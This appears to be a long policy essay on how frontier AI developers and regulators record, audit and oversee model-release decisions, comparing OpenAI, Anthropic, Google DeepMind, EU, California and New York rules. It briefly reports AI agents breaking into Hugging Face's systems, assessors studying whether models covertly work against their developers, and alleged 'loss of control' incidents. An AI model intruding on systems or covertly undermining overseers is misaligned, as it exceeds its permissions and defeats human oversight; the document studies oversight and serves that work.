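OpenAI records the results of its risk assessment in a Model Report. For models covered by EU law, it promises to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds. Every six months it also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip that update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception saves work on a report that will soon matter less, but people may keep using the older model after the new one arrives.

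The framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying with the law in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, but it doesn't name a person. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release.

OpenAI is more specific about recording changes to the framework itself. Its legal department oversees them, material changes go to two boards or their committees, and the company publishes a changelog with its justifications within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore more easily learn why OpenAI changed a rule than why an executive applied it a certain way.

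### What OpenAI has changed since August 2026

On 18 August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described a rewrite already under way.

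In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to publish a further update before any of its models reached the Critical level, and it promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by mid-November. It was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated a second model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

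OpenAI published its new safeguards in blog posts instead. Those posts may count as specifying safeguards, because the 2025 framework didn't require a particular form. But a blog post has no version number or changelog, so anyone who wants to know which rules applied to Astra has to piece them together from several pages.

Some of the changes would improve the record. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. These documents would exist months before the final release meeting, early enough to affect how the developer builds the model.

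OpenAI would ideally like these documents to be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called using safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them in September.

By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release. This should leave a record of some of the earlier decisions that Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about losing. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing every release the framework covered.

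The new wording may apply only to smaller decisions, and the old rule may still apply to releases. If the new wording has replaced the old rule, some releases could go ahead without any reasoning from the group. The group's reasoning is the only internal deliberation the 2025 framework promises to document.

It is also unclear who writes the reports. The 2025 framework doesn't assign the Capabilities Report to any team, so a reorganisation could change whose judgement it contains without breaking a rule. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained. Entry 31 makes authorship clear by naming Ward as the writer and Reyes as the source of the test results.

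### Justifying a release and explaining a decision

Even a good safety case leaves out much of what entry 31 contains. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough, and its strength shouldn't depend on who makes it. It doesn't have to mention that a competitor launches on Monday or that the head of testing wanted two more weeks.

Ziosi and colleagues' review of open problems, published in April 2026, uses the phrase "justifying deployment decisions". The phrase probably refers to showing that the remaining risk is acceptable, since the review excludes recording and reporting. Such a justification may be correct even if it played no part in the decision. For example, Marsh could decide first and then commission a safety case that turns out to be excellent.

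Developers need both a safety case and a record of the decision. An expert can use the safety case to check whether the filter works, but can't do that from a list of names and objections. Only the decision record can show that Marsh saw the safety case before she decided.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI acknowledges that it modelled its two reports partly on a policy from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether a model could go ahead. Before a release, they had to share their decision, the capability report and any feedback from inside or outside the company with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

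This came closer than OpenAI's rules to a duty to record dissent, because a tester's written criticism would reach people who could act on it. But Anthropic expected to collect feedback before the decision mainly when the stakes were high. Otherwise it expected to collect it afterwards, to improve later reports. The executives also didn't have to answer each criticism. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of three developers' policies, likewise describes an escalation to Anthropic's board and trust in high-risk cases.

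Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The new version relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each explains how its models' abilities, the main threats and the company's safeguards fit together, and estimates the overall risk. Like a decision log, such a report can reveal a danger that builds up over several releases.

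The drawback is that regular reports are not naturally tied to particular decisions. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two reports, it promises to publish an account of how that model changes its analysis. This account covers the evidence, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what the deciding group discussed in the week before the release.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relies more on committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case, and a governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The company also sets alert thresholds that call for a response plan. According to the 2025 comparison, the bodies that approve the plan include Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council,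 its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

The wording lets Google choose the council that suits the problem. It also means the public can't tell in advance who will decide, and each council could later say it thought another was in charge. The framework doesn't require the approving council to record objections or name the members who voted for a release. Google may keep thorough minutes of these meetings, but its published rules don't require it to.

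### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU has the most detailed legal rules. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and document their adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how they can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

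The Code requires each signatory to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Much of the report documents risk, including the tests, the results and the safeguards. But one part, headed "reasons for proceeding", has three elements:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
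- a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision

The third element is a duty to document the decision itself. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the first two elements almost word for word but omits the third. The framework is only a public summary, so the omission doesn't release OpenAI from the duty, and the company may describe its decisions fully in its reports to the AI Office.

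The duty is also easy to satisfy. Marsh could truthfully write that the company's leadership decided to proceed after reviewing the test results and consulting its head of testing. This would describe how the company decided, but it would hide the disagreement just as the bland minutes did. The Code doesn't require the name of the person who decided or a list of the options.

The Code gives outside critics more opportunity than inside ones to put their objections on record. If independent evaluators have tested a model, the company must generally include their available reports, subject to confidentiality agreements. An outside tester who wanted two more weeks could therefore say so in a document that reaches the regulator. Reyes has no equivalent right. The Code does call for companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to protect them from retaliation, but a company can do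 both without recording the challenges.

A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days to finish a late report, but it must immediately send an interim version that includes its reasons for proceeding. If Marsh's company released on Friday 6 November, it could delay the technical detail until 27 November, but not its reasons. This is sensible because a company may reasonably need more time to write up its tests, but it should already know why it released the model.

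Signatories must keep technical documentation, including detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so they can show the AI Office that they followed the Code. They don't have to keep this information in one place and can assemble it when the office asks. That saves paperwork, but it allows a company to write up its decisions after it knows how they turned out.

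### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

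A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. Part of the framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. By the time of each release, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework.

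So a developer has to describe its method for making decisions once, in general terms, and then report on the risk for each release. SB 53 doesn't require it to explain why it released a particular model. If Marsh's company were large enough, it could comply by summarising Reyes's tests and leaving out what she thought of them.

But the law also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework to record every objection to a release and then fails to, California's attorney general can sue. This makes good promises more valuable to the public, but it also gives each company's lawyers a reason to remove them, since a developer can't be sued for breaking a promise it never made.

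OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but its promise to document the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning is in the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond the law. The newer framework refers to the older one for details of how OpenAI governs releases, so a court might treat part of the Preparedness Framework as binding. That would be harder to argue than if the promise were in the Frontier Governance Framework itself.

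When a developer redacts a published document, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, it must explain why as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves withheld evidence only if the developer wrote it down, so it doesn't cover objections that nobody recorded.

SB 53 creates one written route for objections. Large developers must let employees who work on serious risks report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation, and must normally share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

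Reyes's "I wouldn't ship it yet" would probably not meet that standard. Even if it did, the board might not read her report until well after Friday. The procedure suits serious alarms about a company's conduct, but most objections to a release are ordinary disagreements about whether the evidence is good enough.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. In *Pacing our model development*, the company called for requirements to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such monitoring would produce evidence earlier, but a developer could comply without recording anything more about who approved the release.

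### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward.

That would have been the strictest American duty to document risk. An outsider could have learned, for example, which 40 attacks Reyes tried, which version of the system she used, and whether another tester would get the same 3 successes. But even this version did not require developers to record who decided to release a model or who objected.

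Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The final law dropped the requirement for repeatable records and closely follows California's, requiring a published framework and a transparency report for each new model. Because the laws are so similar, developers that operate in both states can use much the same documents, but New York has the same gap as California in what developers must record about a decision.

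### How twelve frameworks scored

Because these laws depend so heavily on what developers promise, the quality of developers' frameworks matters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through internal and external oversight, among the elements these policies share. This shows only that developers address accountability, which they could do with one sentence about a committee.

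In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a more demanding comparison, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

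The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. So the low scores don't come only from a few careless companies.

The governance criteria covered how companies make decisions, who can challenge management, internal and external audit, board oversight, safety culture and transparency. They included whether a company has a clear procedure for deciding to go ahead with a release or stop it, and whether each major risk has an owner. Meeting these criteria helps a company keep a good decision record, but a company can meet them without keeping one. For example, it could appoint a risk officer to challenge the chief executive without recording what the officer said.

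Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written in their frameworks, so a company with careful private minutes could score lower than one with elaborate promises that it ignores. The total score also depends on the choice of criteria, and standards from industries such as aviation may require more precision than anyone can yet achieve with AI. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed. Still, SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the text is worth scoring even if practice is sometimes better.

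The table compares what each set of rules requires for the releases it covers. "No" means the published rules don't require the item, though a developer may record it anyway.

| Rules | Evidence about risk | Reasons for release | Objections | Name of the person who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Yes. A Capabilities Report before release, and a Safeguards Report for models at the High level or above | Yes. The advisory group's reasoning on file, and the company's published for major releases | No | No. Only the role: the chief executive or a delegate |
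| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes. A Model Report | Yes. Why the risks are acceptable and what would change that | No | No. Only the two responsible companies |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes. A Risk Report every three to six months | Partly. An assessment of overall risk, not tied to one release | In the 2025 version, any internal feedback went to the board and the trust | In the 2025 version, only the roles: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
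| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Yes. A safety case once a model reaches a critical level | Yes. Why the risks are acceptable | No | No. A governance body approves |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes. A Model Report, with technical documentation kept for ten years | Yes. Why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided | Only those in outside evaluators' reports | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes. Published summaries, with redacted information kept for five years | No, unless the developer's own framework promises them | Only reports of serious danger or lawbreaking | No |
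| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes. Published summaries | No, unless the developer's own framework promises them | No | No |

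## Who outside an AI developer can read its records, and what can they do?

The outsiders who see most of an AI developer's records usually can't stop a release, and the regulator that can restrict one sees much less. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same split, in which the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties. The company employs the closest readers, so they are barely outsiders.

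### Internal auditors

Internal auditors report to the board, so the managers they check have less control over the findings. Banks and listed companies routinely have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI developers use them too, partly because the EU's Code of Practice requires someone to be responsible for telling the board whether risk management works. The paper lists records an auditor could request and a test for each. Four of these records directly concern a release.

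| Record | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Unredacted minutes of the board and risk committee, including challenges | Did any release go ahead despite documented safety concerns or dissent that nobody had resolved? |
| The safety framework | Has it ever stopped or materially changed a release? |
| The company's statement of how much risk it accepts | Did any release breach the limits or rely on an exception? |
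| Saved copies of the model | Is the version that testers examined the one the company released? |

The last test compares the fingerprints of the two versions, so it would have caught the mix-up between versions 2.3 and 2.4 even if Ward had never looked up the number.

Gomez and colleagues describe the first test in a single line, so the auditor has to work out the steps. She should probably start with the engineers' log of releases, because the minutes won't include a release that never went to a committee. For each release, she would look for objections made beforehand and the answer to each, then ask the people who objected whether the record was fair.

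She also needs to define "unresolved". In entry 31, Marsh accepted Reyes's objection for the public release but overruled it for the 400 business customers. Requiring the objector's agreement would give Reyes a veto, but if any written answer were enough, "noted, proceeding" would count as a resolution. A workable rule might require someone with authority to address the substance of the objection in writing before the release.

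Auditors often check a sample, but that works badly here. Suppose 3 of a company's 30 releases went ahead over unresolved objections, and the auditor picks 10 releases at random. The chance that she misses all three is

(20/30) × (19/29) × (18/28) ≈ 28%

With so few releases, she should check them all.

The test can find only dissent that somebody wrote down, so Marsh's company passes if the minutes read "the committee noted some concerns". The interviews matter because they can reveal dissent that the minutes leave out. Gomez and colleagues argue that without evidence from interviews and incident records, an auditor can judge whether a procedure is well designed but can't tell whether people follow it. Their example is Boeing's 737 MAX, where written procedures existed but audits found a systematic failure to follow them.

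Internal auditors send their findings to managers and the board and don't usually publish them. They can't stop a release, although the board can. They would also struggle to report in time, because even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks and Marsh had a day. At the pace the paper cites, a developer makes a major release roughly every 110 days, so a rapid review could finish before the next one, but an annual audit might not arrive until three more releases have gone out.

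A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the third arrangement, because outsiders add credibility and the most sensitive material can stay with the company's own staff. Audits take resources, though a modest amount for a large developer. The paper's sample plan allows 100 days for an audit of one set of dangerous-capability tests. Checking minutes and decision rights takes the fewest resources of any kind of audit, since it needs little technical equipment and doesn't hold up engineers. The paper proposes a design and reports no results from a developer that has tried it.

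### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its systems and staff. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access excludes customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted information.

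Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets.

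METR had more limited rights earlier in the year, when it worked on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participating developer and could disclose only the non-public information that the developers approved.

In May, METR (2026) also published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that one piece of evidence, a survey about how people used the model, was too small and badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. So an evaluator that relies on a company's cooperation can still criticise it publicly, but METR could not make Anthropic change anything.

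### What Anthropic redacted

METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The main result, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

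Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. One important loss, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is the redacted analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers still learn that METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but they can't check its reasons.

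Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. This argument is serious but hard for an outsider to assess, because the same deletion can protect both the public and the company's lead, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

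METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and reported a discrepancy without revealing any secrets. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator could do the same for a release. For example, someone who had read both entry 31 and Marsh's press release could tell the public that the head of testing had objected and that the press release left this out, without describing any attacks.

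METR takes donations rather than fees, though developers have given it free use of their models. McCandlish described this assessment as separate from the embedded programme, which began while the assessment was under way. The terms for the embedded team appear stronger, but it's too early to say how often Anthropic will use its right to redact.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that his company would also give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length, and other reports add details of some of the limits.

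| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | One training run at first |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
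| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for having the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

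Mowshowitz's middle position seems about right. He thinks the organisations are credible and the questions are worth asking, but that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

More access would help only if assessors had time to use it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An assessor with a thousand pages of minutes and a week to read them would have the same problem. A short entry with a fixed place for objections would be far easier to check.

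### When an employee tells an assessor something

Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose Apollo had the same agreement with Marsh's company, and Reyes told Apollo's assessors over lunch that she had wanted two more weeks of testing. If the assessors had seen entry 31, they could cite her objection from there. If the company had kept only bland minutes, they would have to ask the company to confirm what Reyes said. Marsh would then learn that somebody had told them, and she could easily guess who because only four people were at the meeting.

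There are decent reasons for such a rule. People misremember meetings and repeat gossip, and a company should have a chance to correct an error before it is published. The company also has some reason to cooperate, because the assessor can report a refusal. But readers learn little from a refusal unless they know roughly what the company refused to confirm, and the assessor may have to stay vague about that to protect the person who spoke.

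The rules on who may talk to assessors are a bigger obstacle. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Employees who are worried about a release but are not on the list would therefore be unable to discuss it with Apollo without the company knowing. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would make such conversations safer.

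Informal disclosure can help an assessor find where to look, but it's a poor substitute for a record. Someone has to be willing to take a risk, and under Apollo's rule the assessor may be unable to use what they hear. Reyes doesn't have to disclose anything if her objection is already in the file.

### Do evaluators see how the company decided?

None of these arrangements appears to promise an evaluator the minutes or written reasons of the people who approve a release. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive includes model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with researchers and engineers. Those discussions would help an assessor understand a test result, but they are not a record of what the Safety Advisory Group argued about or why an executive overruled it. OpenAI says the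 first assessments cover the models' alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer, because METR can publish findings about the company's practices. If Anthropic's risk assessment teams can read the discussion before a release, METR can probably read it too. If the executives discuss the decision in a separate document, or the company treats the discussion as legal advice, METR may see only the evidence the executives received and their decision.

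Gomez and colleagues rank model weights and system logs as the most dangerous information to share, and board minutes as among the least. They call governance documents the clearest case for unrestricted access, since a leak would mostly harm the company's reputation. It is therefore strange that evaluators are getting some of the dangerous material but have no clear right to the minutes. This may be partly because METR and Apollo are technical organisations and asked for what they know how to study. Companies also have more to fear in a lawsuit from minutes than from a model checkpoint.

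A developer could close the gap with little effort by adding the entries for recent releases, with the attack details removed, to what its evaluators receive. The evaluators could then check whether the results reached the people who decided on each release, which no test of a model can show.

### Auditors required by law

An embedded evaluator works on terms it negotiated with the company. A law could set at least some of those terms instead. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and legislators in California have proposed two ways to organise a market for such audits.

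SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had some protection against lawsuits by people harmed by their systems. This would have given developers a reason to invite auditors in, but also to look for the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, with poor results. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would keep a public list and take reports of misconduct. This might expose bad auditors, but it wouldn't establish what auditors should ask for.

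An audit's usefulness also depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor only has to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and the framework doesn't require anyone to record objections, the developer can pass without showing the auditor any. An audit law would improve decision records more if it listed the questions that Gomez and colleagues want answered, starting with whether any release went ahead despite unresolved dissent. Even then, the auditor would normally report after the release, so refusing a certificate could hurt the company badly but usually couldn't stop the release.

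At the federal level, outside access to developers' records rests only on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Anthropic describes the relevant part as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. The pledge lets each company choose who reads its records, and nobody can sue if that reader sees very little. It may still have had some effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI both cited it within seven weeks of signing.

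### Regulators

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any outside reader. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand the documents that a developer of a general-purpose model must keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code.

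If Marsh's company had signed the Code of Practice, it would have had to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a description of how it decided to release version 2.4. An official who found the description lacking in detail could ask for entry 31. The AI Office might also be able to obtain Dunne's separate note of legal advice. In competition cases, the EU's highest court has refused to treat advice from in-house lawyers as privileged, as it confirmed in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010). It is unsettled whether the same would apply under the AI Act.

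The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers for violations such as giving it misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little about what it reads. It normally acts after a release, because the law doesn't require developers to wait for its approval. If it took version 2.4 off the European market, customers would still have the attack code they had already copied.

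California relies more on reports and lawsuits. Under SB 53, developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Those reports are exempt from public records requests. The attorney general can also sue. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand documents and question executives under oath. They might then read release deliberations that OpenAI hasn't promised to show any of its four assessors.

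Members of the public mostly see the records only after others have redacted them. They can stop buying a product, refuse to invest or press their representatives for a law, but all of these take much longer than a release.

### A supervisor who can stop a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to read the full decision record and have the authority to halt a release. The supervisor must not be paid by the company or answer to it, even when working in its building. They compare the role to a football referee's, since players don't call their own fouls.

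The proposal has three steps. The developer would first publish summaries and counts of its decisions, then sign a contract giving an outsider the power to order a stop. Finally, a law would make the arrangement last. Only the first step is proposed for now. The developer should also show that any stop works, because someone has used it or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

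The case for giving outsiders the power to stop a release is strongest where the harm can't be reversed. If criminals have already copied a model, a highly critical report from METR won't change anything about that model. A power to stop would also make the record matter more when the release is decided, because Marsh would have to write an answer to Reyes that satisfied someone who didn't work for her.

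Letting a supervisor read sensitive material adds a risk of leaks, but this is the easiest objection to meet. Six METR employees already have broad access inside Anthropic, so companies evidently think they can manage the risk. The supervisor could also read the record on the company's premises and publish only the decision. The harder problem is that outsiders couldn't check whether the supervisor was doing a good job, just as they can't check METR's view of the bottlenecks.

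Capture is more worrying, because a supervisor who works beside the engineers for years may come to see the company's deadlines as reasonable. Critics of the US drug regulator thought this had happened with Biogen. If the supervisor works under a contract with the company, it could also decline to renew the contract of one who said no too often. Paying supervisors from a levy on all developers and appointing them for a fixed term would help with that, but both probably need a law. Few people also understand these systems well enough to do the job, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to.

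Then there is the cost of mistakes. Suppose developers make 20 major releases a year and one of them is dangerous. A supervisor who catches 70% of dangerous releases and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones would make

(1 × 0.7) + (19 × 0.1) = 2.6

stops a year on average, of which only 0.7, or about 27%, would be justified. If each wrongful stop lasted two weeks, developers would lose just under four weeks between them. That is a small price for preventing most catastrophes and a high one for preventing minor nuisances. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But when dangerous releases are rare, even a good supervisor will usually turn out to have stopped a safe one, and companies will use that to argue for removing the power.

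Stopping one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a developer that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. This is a stronger objection to a contract with a single developer than to a law.

A narrower power would avoid some of these problems. The supervisor could hold a release only if its entry was missing, if the company had tested a different version, or if nobody had answered a written objection. A reader could check these facts in an afternoon without being a better judge of attack code than Reyes. Marsh could end the hold by supplying what was missing, so she would lose days rather than months. This power would not stop a dangerous release whose records were complete, but it would have allowed the supervisor to hold version 2.4.

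## How far does a record hold back the people who decide?

Unless a supervisor can hold the release, entry 31 restrains Marsh only if she expects it to have consequences for her later. She benefits immediately from releasing on Friday, whereas a critical reader of the entry might harm her only afterwards.

### When the expected loss exceeds the gain

In a simple model, a record deters a hasty release when

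q × s × L > G

where q is the chance that an independent person reads the record, s is the chance that this reader finds fault, L is the loss that follows and G is the gain from releasing now. Suppose Marsh values the Friday launch at 100 points and would lose 1,000 points if a reader found fault.

| Situation | q | s | Expected loss (q × s × 1,000) | Does it exceed the gain of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
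| Outsiders seldom read the record | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | No |
| Outsiders read it more often | 0.3 | 0.5 | 150 | Yes |
| They read it as often, but the paperwork is impressive | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60 | No |

The numbers are only illustrative. With these values of s and L, the record deters Marsh only if she expects someone to read it more than 20% of the time. The last row shows how paperwork can backfire. If a consultant expands a weak entry into two hundred confident pages, a poor decision looks sound, and Marsh has less to fear from releasing than she had with the short entry.

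The model also assumes that nobody would blame Marsh for a careful release, but readers often do after a disaster. If they would blame her for a careful release 30% of the time, haste adds only 20 percentage points to her risk of blame, and the expected loss from haste falls to 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60. A reviewer who condemns every release that goes wrong therefore gives her little reason to take care.

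Fines alone cannot easily make L large enough. California's maximum fine for breaking a published framework is $1 million, which a company at the law's revenue threshold takes in about every 18 hours. Lawsuits, lost customers and dismissal can cost much more, but they are less certain.

The model works only if Marsh suspects that the release is hasty. If she believes that the filter will hold, she will set s close to zero and no realistic penalty will stop her. Somebody then has to change her mind, and helping to do that is a different use of the record.

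### How often do boards with full minutes refuse?

Researchers rarely see what directors say to each other. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered one year per company between 2007 and 2009 and included what each person said, so they were closer to transcripts than to ordinary minutes. They covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 1,037 decisions and 1,422 updates that required no decision.

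The boards voted against management outright in 0.9% of decisions and partly against it in another 1.5%, or about one decision in forty altogether. On business matters the rate was only 1%. (The paper's abstract gives 3.3% for disagreement with the chief executive, but the body of the paper uses that figure for votes that weren't unanimous.)

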